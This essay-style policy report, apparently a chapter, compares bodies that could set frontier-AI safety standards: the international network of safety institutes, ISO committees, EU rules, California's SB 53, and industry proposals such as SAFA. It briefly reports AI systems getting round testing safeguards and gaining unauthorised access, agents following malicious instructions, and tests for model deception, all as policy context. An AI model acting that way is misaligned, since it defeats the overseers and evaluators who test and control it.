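In November 2024, the institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

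The network's purpose has also narrowed. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 governments and the EU promised to identify the point at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, and to develop compatible systems of safety testing (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*). The network now works on the science of measurement. Governments can agree more easily on how to measure a risk than on how much of it to accept, and the leading governments disagree more about how much to accept than they did in 2024. Measurement also has to come first in some sense, because a threshold is useless if two laboratories put the same model on different sides of it.

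Two institutes can test the same model on the same task and get very different results. If the model solves the task one time in five, an institute that allows a single attempt will record a success rate of 20%. An institute that allows ten attempts, and counts the task as solved if any of them works, will record 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Both figures are correct, but the first describes what an ordinary user would see and the second what a patient attacker could achieve.

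### Three joint tests

The members ran three exercises to find out how far their methods agreed.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General academic knowledge, inventing facts that are not in a supplied text, and ability in several languages |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Refusing requests involving privacy breaches, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, and resisting attempts to bypass safeguards |
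| July 2025 | A mix of open-weight and closed models working as agents | Leaking sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks |

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, a pilot. Singapore's institute led the second, which was mainly about language. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested both models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Both people and an AI model graded the answers.

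The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the pattern depended on the type of harm. Agreement between the AI grader and the human reviewers also varied, so the grading could account for part of an apparent difference between two languages. The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture instead of following the English word for word, more testing of the AI grader's instructions, and clearer rules for the human reviewers. A single institute working in English would have missed most of these modest lessons.

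By the third exercise, the participants had decided that testing agents was too new for the scores to mean much, so they concentrated on the method. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. An agent's result depends on many choices that a chatbot test does not involve, such as which tools the agent can use and how many steps it may take.

Two features of the exercises limit what a future steward can learn from them. The first two used open-weight models, so every institute could run an identical file. With a closed frontier model, each institute would need the developer's permission. The United States also became less involved. It helped lead the pilot, but the published participant lists for the two later exercises name only the other nine members.

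### What the members agreed afterwards

In February 2026 the network published eight points of consensus, which AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises. Under these points, evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they begin, choose settings to suit that purpose, and check transcripts for errors. They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, describe each test separately, give estimates of uncertainty and state the main findings in plain language. They should also consider how a model behaves in different languages and cultures, a point the 2025 exercise had illustrated.

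Members and companies still had not agreed on whether a test should always start from a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, which measurements to make first when money is short, what to keep secret, how flexible a report template should be, or how to test a complete product instead of only the model inside it.

The network finished its first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul later in 2026. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is meant for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose a benchmark, which settings and scoring rules to hold constant so that results are comparable, how to bring out a model's full ability, and what logs to keep. Three members wrote separately about open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole products, and France's about priorities.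 Canada's argued for publishing as much as possible about methods while withholding details that could help an attacker or leak into a model's training data and spoil the test.

The guidance is the closest thing the institutes have produced to an RFC, but ignoring it carries no technical penalty. An evaluator can still produce and publish a number without following the guidance, and readers would have to notice that for themselves.

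### Fort's three routes to an international standard

Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, proposed early on that institutes should feed their technical work into international standards. The case for this is that institutes have both expert staff and a government's standing, already work with one another across borders, and can bring together a country's companies and researchers and speak for the public interest. Established standards bodies are slower, and Fort notes that they typically revise a standard every five years.

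The paper compares three groups of countries in which institutes could work, rating each by how quickly it could respond to new technology, how widely people would accept its standards, and how much expertise it would have.

| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
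| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The broad membership of the international AI standards committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

Fort does not treat these as rivals. Institutes would take part in all three and keep them consistent.

Something close to the first group now exists. The network has the same members as the Seoul Declaration, except that it includes Kenya and not Germany or Italy. National work has also fed into its guidance, much as hoped in the paper. CAISI drafted a document on automated benchmark tests and asked for public comment. NIST says the network's points of consensus reflect many of CAISI's efforts, and the Seoul guidance builds on NIST's document.

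The network's documents explain how to test a model but don't define what result would be too dangerous. Governments had promised such thresholds in Seoul, and they were Fort's example of what like-minded governments could agree on quickly. The guidance is also advice from ten members, and a formal standards body would have to adopt it before it became an international standard. The American and Chinese institutes have not formed the second group. Fort's judgement that the first group would be fast looks roughly right, since the network published guidance less than two years after its founding, but it was fast partly because it left out thresholds, the hardest question.

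### Governments ask for a stronger body

In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for international oversight of frontier AI (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), cites recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

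The leaders want companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing by independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". The institution would need those thresholds to be defined, and the network has not written them.

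The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) points out that the United States and China did not sign. Their companies build nearly all frontier models, so the signatories were mostly calling for oversight of other countries' industries. The signatories still have some power because those companies want to sell to them.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) followed on 9 November, signed by nine governments and nine companies. The signatories include Britain, France, Japan, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but not the United States or Google. They recognise that the network can help make test results comparable, and they agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to build a public repository of tests and results. That will require the report template that the network failed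 to agree on in February.

Testing would be mandatory under the September call, but the developers that signed the declaration agreed only to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. This could mean doing no more than they already do. A public repository would still let outsiders compare tests that institutes and companies now describe in separate reports, and it would be easy to see if a developer contributed nothing.

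Every member of the network except South Korea and the United States appears in the declaration or in the list of September signatories that Finland published on the 21st. Most members therefore want more than a forum for measurement, but the United States, which has the most advanced models, has not joined them.

### China outside the network

China has never belonged to the network. In February 2025, Chinese research organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the safety institutes. That July, the Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The government prefers forums that include developing countries and give the United States no special position. The network doesn't fit that preference, because it has only ten members and the United States helped to found it.

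American policy gives China little reason to reconsider. NIST says CAISI participates in the network to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter "authoritarian influence", and that the centre will keep advocating for US interests there. CAISI has also published tests of Chinese models, reporting in September 2025 that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. The finding may well have been correct, but Lutnick used it to warn against relying on foreign AI. A Chinese developer could reasonably see the centre as part of a competitor's sales effort.

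The United States and China are both willing to sign general statements about AI. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, they joined dozens of other countries in calling for "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI, in a text with no binding commitments (The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*). According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, they have moved further apart since then. At a UN session on AI governance, the United States sent a White House adviser who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. In the consultations before the session, governments were the only group to put building countries' technical capacity first, while most other groups chose safety. China could probably win support from many of those governments by offering them help with AI, whether or not it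 accepted anyone's tests.

### Whether states can be neutral testers

Institutes serve a shared need, although a weaker one than the need for a common protocol. If ten countries each required their own cyber test, a developer would have to prepare ten versions of much the same evidence. One agreed method would avoid that duplication, but developers benefit only if governments require the tests. The EU, a member of the network, already requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, so the network's methods could become useful to companies that sell there.

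The institutes' main advantage over any outside standards group is that they can inspect far more than the public can. Outsiders can also inspect the network's methods, but the results are harder to check. Of the two leading institutes, AISI still publishes research and practical guides for evaluators, while CAISI has stopped issuing its reports. The NSA's tests are classified. Even where the secrecy is justified, a company that failed a secret test could not show that the testers were wrong, whereas an engineer who disagrees with a working group can show that the group is wrong.

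Safety institutes compare least favourably with the internet's stewards on control. The US government gave up the root zone only on condition that no government took its place, and safety institutes are government bodies by definition. A new minister can change their names, priorities and budgets, and both Britain and the United States did so within two years. Spreading control among the network's ten members helps, but the network cannot make the US government share a model or keep a director in post.

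A company that stopped cooperating with AISI could still sell its models in Britain, though it would attract criticism and lose some free expert testing. In the United States, refusing might now delay a company's launch. That penalty comes from the Commerce Department's power over exports, so it would work equally well if CAISI's tests were bad and developers had no respect for them. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies are planning their own standards body without government oversight. This might leave CAISI with little more than the tests that need classified knowledge.

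## Could formal standards bodies be the steward?

Formal standards bodies could turn the safety institutes' guidance into an international standard. They follow recognised procedures, usually with votes by national delegations. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a committee that ISO runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology. Unlike the institutes' network, SC 42 includes both the United States and China.

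### One country, one vote

SC 42 first met in April 2018. By December 2020 it had 31 participating countries and 16 observers but only six published standards, according to ISO. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* now lists 45.

Each country takes part through its national standards body, which nominates experts and casts one vote. An American, Wael Diab, chairs the committee, and the American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit, provides the secretariat. People from Canada, Ireland and Japan lead working groups, and someone from China leads the group on computational methods (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). Outside organisations such as the European Commission, Consumers International and MLCommons, which builds AI benchmarks, can contribute but not vote.

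A standard goes through roughly these steps:

1. A member proposes a project. Two thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve it, and several must promise experts.
2. A working group of those experts writes a draft.
3. The committee's members comment, and the group revises the draft until the committee agrees to move on.
4. National bodies vote on the result. At least two thirds of the participating countries' votes must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against.
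5. A final yes-or-no vote follows, unless the draft needed no technical changes after the previous one. ISO and IEC then publish the standard.

If all 31 countries of 2020 voted at the fourth step and nobody else did, a draft would pass with a vote of 24 to 7 and fail with 23 to 8. ISO ignores votes against a draft that come without a technical reason, much as an IETF chair can ignore a hundred supporters who don't give a reason. But ISO counts the remaining objections rather than weighing them, so eight countries with weak reasons can stop a draft even though a single engineer with a very good reason can't.

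The best-known AI standard from this process is ISO/IEC 42001. SC 42 set up an advisory group in October 2019 to consider such a standard, accepted the case for it in April 2020 and approved the project that October. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023, more than four years after the work began. In that time OpenAI released GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Fort adds that the committee doesn't set its own agenda, so it would take up a test for frontier models only if a member proposed one.

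### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard for organisations that build or use AI. It describes a management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and records through which an organisation controls its work. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff must assess the risks of their AI systems, decide how to deal with those risks, and consider the systems' effects on individuals and society. The organisation must also audit itself, have its managers review the results, and correct what went wrong.

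An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from. An organisation can leave out a control if it explains why. An outside auditor can then certify that the organisation meets the standard.

Suppose two certified developers each find that a new model gives a novice substantial help with making a dangerous virus. Each must assess the risk by its own written procedure and record the decision. One decides the risk is too high and holds its model back, while the other has set a more tolerant limit and releases its model. Both could keep their certificates, because the standard specifies neither a test for dangerous abilities nor a score that would be too high.

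This is partly because the standard is broad enough that a bank using a chatbot can follow it, as can the company that trained the model. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate gives corporate customers useful evidence that somebody is in charge of AI risks and keeps records of them. But an auditor certifies a defined part of the business, which may exclude models that only the developer's staff use.

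### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

ISO standards are voluntary, but lawmakers can make their criteria binding by referring to them in legislation, as Fort notes. The simplest way is to require companies to comply with a particular standard. European product law usually takes a less strict approach, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains.

The law sets a broad requirement, and the Commission asks the European standards bodies to work out the technical details. Commission officials attend the meetings but don't write the text. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. This makes it a "harmonised standard", and a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means public authorities must treat the product as meeting the legal requirement unless they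 can prove otherwise.

For example, the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of software that ranks job applicants. Without a harmonised standard, the software's maker would have to persuade an inspector that its own approach was good enough. If a standard existed, the maker could show that it had followed the relevant clauses, and the inspector would have to find the fault. The maker could still use another method, but few companies would choose to take on the burden of proof.

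### Europe's late standards

Two organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards for the AI Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. The request covered ten areas, including risk management, data quality and cybersecurity. The two organisations missed the first deadline, April 2025, and a second that August, according to an October 2026 update to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

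The experts work in a joint committee, which they join through 34 national bodies (Euronews, 2025). Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an AI standards consortium, calls it one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Smith blames the delay on seeking consensus in such a group, the complexity of the subject, and legal requirements that no international standard covered. For instance, the Commission could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that the Act requires. In 2024 the Commission's Joint Research Centre had already reported that committee members were struggling to agree on which new standards to start and what they should cover.

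In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They cut the number of stages before publication and gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

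The first standard, EN 18286, followed on 12 July 2026 and gained its presumption of conformity on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. By then, almost three and a half years had passed since the Commission's request, and the other standards were still unfinished. EN 18286 gives companies a clearer way to show that their quality management meets the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything", but it too is a process standard.

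By then lawmakers had postponed the duties that the standards were meant to support. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its stated reasons include the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

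The Commission wanted the start date to depend on when the standards and other guidance were ready. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This means a slow committee, or members who want a delay, can't influence when the law begins. But companies get the full delay even if the standards are ready early, and the standards may still not be ready by December 2027.

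People outside the process have also found it hard to follow. A complaint to the European Ombudsman concerned the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on their AI committee. On 27 November 2026 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

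### The code of practice for frontier models

The high-risk standards cover uses of AI, while a separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models like Claude and Gemini. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. It relies instead on a code of practice that independent experts drafted between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

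That chapter addresses the dangers of frontier AI much more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. It names risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, including loss of human control and help with chemical and biological weapons. One of its commitments covers responsibility inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must decide who owns each risk, who oversees it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is done properly. The developer must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

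Each developer still proposes its own limits for acceptable risk, so two signatories could again reach different decisions about the same model. But unlike under ISO/IEC 42001, Commission officials can question the reasoning, and since August 2026 they have been able to fine a developer that breaks the law.

The code does not provide a presumption of conformity. The 2026 amendment describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and ends the Commission's power to approve them by formal legal act, though developers can still rely on a code that officials have judged adequate. Europe therefore has a formal standard with strong legal effect for managing high-risk systems, and a weaker code, written faster, for the models that worry safety researchers most. The code took less than a year because a few experts controlled the text and no national bodies had to vote on it.

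### SB 53 and standards that do not exist yet

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, refers to standards without choosing any. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained, or are training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce risks, and how they use national, international and industry standards. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures*.

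California's AI law requires large developers to explain how they use standards, but a developer could answer by describing its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which would tell Californians little about what its models can do. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends this approach because the field still has no agreed standards on dangerous behaviour and lawmakers need information before they write stricter rules. The requirement could also become more useful without a new law, because if a respected body published a good test of whether models can help with biological weapons, every large developer would have to explain how it used the test.

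| Instrument | Who writes it | What following it does for a company | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC | Authorities presume that the company complies | High-risk AI systems |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts, for the Commission | Helps to show compliance, without the presumption | General-purpose models |
| Standards under SB 53 | Any recognised national, international or industry body | Gives the company something to report | Large developers' frontier models |

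Critics and supporters disagree about how well anyone can check these reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) accepts that the law holds companies to their own commitments, but objects that it has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie Endowment's report on putting the law into practice, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable. It describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims.

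The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Ziosi and colleagues also write that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A legal power to verify is of little use without people to test the models. Ziosi and colleagues list several decisions California still has to make, including how detailed the frameworks should be and which companies the rules should cover.

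The second of these depends partly on the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A company with sufficient revenue falls under the main duties once it trains one model above that threshold. But the duty to publish a safety report before release, which Lawfare describes, applies only to new or substantially modified frontier models, so a capable model trained with fewer operations could be exempt. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so any weakness in California's definitions may spread.

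### The ITU and China

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency in which governments vote and companies can take part for a fee. It has tried to gain a larger role in AI through an annual summit and groups that do preparatory work for standards. Fort reports that some major American companies have left and that critics consider the ITU's procedures too lax to keep out poor or politically motivated proposals. A frontier safety standard written there would have the backing of many governments but might lack that of the developers whose models it is meant to govern.

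China takes part in SC 42 and also writes its own standards, which have more force at home than ISO's have in most countries. A company must register a chatbot with China's internet regulator before offering it to the public. A 2024 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee sets out the tests. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the chatbot's answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of ones it should not answer.

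This shows that formal bodies can write the kind of pass mark that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. But the Chinese tests mostly concern what a chatbot says, and political censorship is a large part of them. They would reveal little about whether an agent could break into a power company's network. The leading American developers also have little reason to adopt these tests, because they do not offer their chatbots in mainland China.

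### Does working code always win?

The history of OSI is a reason to doubt that a committee can keep up with frontier AI. *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) contrasts OSI's formal process with the running code behind TCP/IP and gives a more recent example. In 2007 the EU's INSPIRE Directive prescribed how governments should share environmental data. Its designers had fixed datasets in mind, and the rules clashed with later sensor networks that report continuously. The Netherlands had to build expensive software to connect its air quality systems. A detailed standard for testing chatbots could have become outdated in the same way once companies began to sell agents.

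Formal agreement has sometimes worked very well. Faveri and colleagues describe the telegraph convention of 1865, where delegates from twenty countries agreed on common rules before incompatible systems became entrenched. The union they founded later became the ITU. But telegraph offices needed to pass messages across borders, and frontier developers mostly lack such a shared need.

Supporters of formal standards can reply that AI safety has no equivalent of TCP/IP. Networks could abandon OSI because TCP/IP gave them another way to exchange data, and an engineer could see within minutes whether it worked. A developer that rejects a safety standard may put nothing in its place. A year without a disaster would not show that rejecting the standard was a good decision, because disasters might be rare even among careless developers.

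The reply is convincing about why a bad safety standard might survive or a good one might fail to spread, but less so as a defence of slow committees, because alternatives exist. Developers have written their own safety frameworks, the institutes have joint testing methods, and Europe has its code of practice. A committee could wait until one of these had proved useful and then adopt it. ISO and IEC already have a procedure for adopting outside specifications. In 2021 they used it for SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, which a Linux Foundation project had developed over the previous decade.

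### Authority on loan from the law

SC 42 meets the condition on control better than the Agentic AI Foundation or the safety institutes do. Each country has at most one vote, companies have none, and both Americans and Chinese hold posts. Companies still have influence through the experts they pay to attend. Equal voting also means that countries without a frontier developer could outvote the few that have one, and the developers could then ignore the result.

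ISO and IEC's work is harder to inspect than the IETF's. Anyone can read an RFC for free, but ISO and IEC sell most of their standards to pay for their work. SC 42 supported making its AI terminology standard free in 2023. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest justified disclosing the ones in dispute. Free texts would help, but a reader still could not repeat an auditor's visit to a developer the way an engineer can repeat a protocol test.

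The other two conditions depend mainly on governments. A company needs a harmonised standard because the AI Act's duties are hard to interpret, and it loses by ignoring the standard because it must then prove compliance another way. Where no law refers to a standard, the main pressure to adopt it comes from customers who ask for a certificate. A developer that dropped ISO/IEC 42001 might lose some corporate contracts, but its models would work as before.

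## Could the AI companies' own standards body be the steward?

Developers can agree on safety standards without waiting for national delegations to vote or a legislature to act. The largest developers have had an industry association since 2023, and three of them now plan a body with a much larger role.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum. To join, a company must show that it supports safety research, including evaluations by outsiders. Members must also help pay for the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

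The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical papers, makes grants to researchers through an AI Safety Fund, and runs an agreement for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities. In May 2025 it published a paper on biological risks. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes an emerging industry consensus on a core threshold, the point at which a model's biological abilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. The governments' network of safety institutes has not defined one. But the Forum's paper is only advice, and each member still decides whether its own model has reached the threshold and what to do next.

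Members cooperate readily when they share an adversary. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were using the Forum to spot Chinese competitors who extracted results from American models to gain an advantage. Copying hurts all three, and a warning from one helps the others, so nobody has to compel them to share warnings.

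Rules that delay a company's own products are harder to keep. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. The group campaigns for binding law, so it has reason to stress the failures. But OpenAI also wrote in its June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments".

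### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body on 14 July 2026. As Hassabis explains in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the United States would set it up, and it would work roughly like this:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "Frontier-class". The rule could apply to any model that reaches them, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are open.
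2. The developer shares the model with the body for review up to 30 days before release.
3. Testers look for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and other high-risk fields, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
4. Developers take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.
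5. After release, the developer and the body work together on any critical flaws that come to light.

Industry would provide most of the money, because skilled testers and the computing power for large tests are expensive. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would design its first tests with the companies, but later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It might replace outdated tests every quarter. If the danger became serious enough, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

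Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares Hassabis's plan with those his two main rivals had published in the preceding weeks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, that could block releases from the day it opened. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an American-led international forum, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries as well as companies. All three men wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, but they disagreed about whether the government alone should judge them.

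Hassabis's review would begin when a company planned to release a model, so testers might never see a model that only the company's own staff used. Thirty days may also be too short to answer some questions. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimating how much AI was speeding up the company's research, although a test of hacking skills can be much quicker.

A harder choice is whether the threshold for a frontier model should rise as models improve. Suppose the body sets it at a score of 80 when the best model scores 85. A year later the best model scores 95, and a start-up releases one that scores 82. If the threshold is still 80, the start-up has to go through a process designed for the largest companies. If the body has raised it to 90, the start-up is exempt, even though its model is roughly as capable as the best model was a year earlier. Hassabis wants the benchmarks to keep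 pace with AI's abilities, and wants to exempt start-ups and academics whose models fall short of the frontier. That approach suits a body worried mainly about new dangers, but it works less well for biological weapons, because a model that helps someone make one is just as dangerous after better models appear.

### How FINRA works

Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. It oversees more than 3,000 firms and gets most of its funding from their fees. Congress first authorised bodies of this kind in 1938, because the government's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not supervise every broker.

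Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, which writes rules for its members. The SEC must approve most changes to those rules. FINRA's staff examine firms, test brokers' knowledge before they can work and watch the markets for suspicious trades.

Suppose a broker trades constantly in a pensioner's account to collect commissions. FINRA can demand the firm's records and bring a case before a hearing panel, which can fine the broker or bar them from the industry. The broker can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Large firms face the same process. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million, partly for giving them misleading information.

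Federal law bars a firm expelled from FINRA from doing business with the public, even though its computers would still connect to those of other brokers and its customers might be happy to stay. FINRA's authority comes from Congress, and brokers could technically operate without it. Router makers, by contrast, follow the IETF's RFCs to stay compatible with one another, and nobody has to join.

The courts also expect government oversight of private regulators. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities, a Utah firm, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The judges thought a private body probably could not put a company out of business on its own authority. A private AI body that could keep a model off the American market would raise the same legal question, so a government agency would probably need the power to overrule it.

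### The White House draft

A contributor to Lawfare had proposed a FINRA for AI in April. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggested a similar body, called a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. According to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, a federal agency would supervise the FARO, which would set safety standards, review companies' procedures and oversee audits before release. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop.

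Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled. In the fullest public account, a summary of The Information's reporting for Chinese readers (*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*), 李 attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia. Stan reports that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations could be true, since Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

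Both men had commercial reasons to object. Meta competes with the three companies that would have had the most influence over the new body, and Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if development slowed. Huang also called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and unscientific, and Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

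### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

李 says the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. The companies were already talking, and The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dates their discussions to before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on developers to coordinate testing and audits. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together on Hassabis's idea.

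On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to proceed without government oversight. The provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to 李, the body would do four things:

- support outside testing of models before deployment;
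- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made;
- accredit independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members thought that the government's testing centre, CAISI, had too few resources and wanted to supplement its existing tests. The group had also not settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work, who could join SAFA or how it would decide which models counted as frontier models. It expected the first round of assessments to exclude Meta and many open-weight developers, though they could be included later if they built a sufficiently capable model. Stan adds that nobody had said what enforcement powers SAFA would have.

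People discussed as possible leaders included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, investor David Friedberg, and former technology advisers to the Biden and Trump administrations. Possible scientific advisers included METR founder Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The group had not yet contacted some of these people, so the list mainly shows that the companies wanted people with political standing and technical credibility.

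By early December the companies had not publicly launched SAFA. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a common limit on model capability but did not say who would check it, which suggests that SAFA's role was still unsettled. OpenAI has also helped to found another body, the Appia Foundation, under the Linux Foundation. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that Appia will turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can use. SAFA's auditors could use those criteria, or the companies could end up supporting two sets of criteria.

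SAFA's founders would be copying FINRA without the SEC or compulsory membership. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, similarly criticizes Amodei for comparing METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf argues that bank supervisors have an effect because serious government penalties back them. A defender of SAFA could answer that it is only the first stage of Hassabis's plan, in which developers would take part voluntarily before the law required it. But Hassabis wanted a federal agency to oversee both stages, and the White House has not promised a second stage.

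### Two industries that tried

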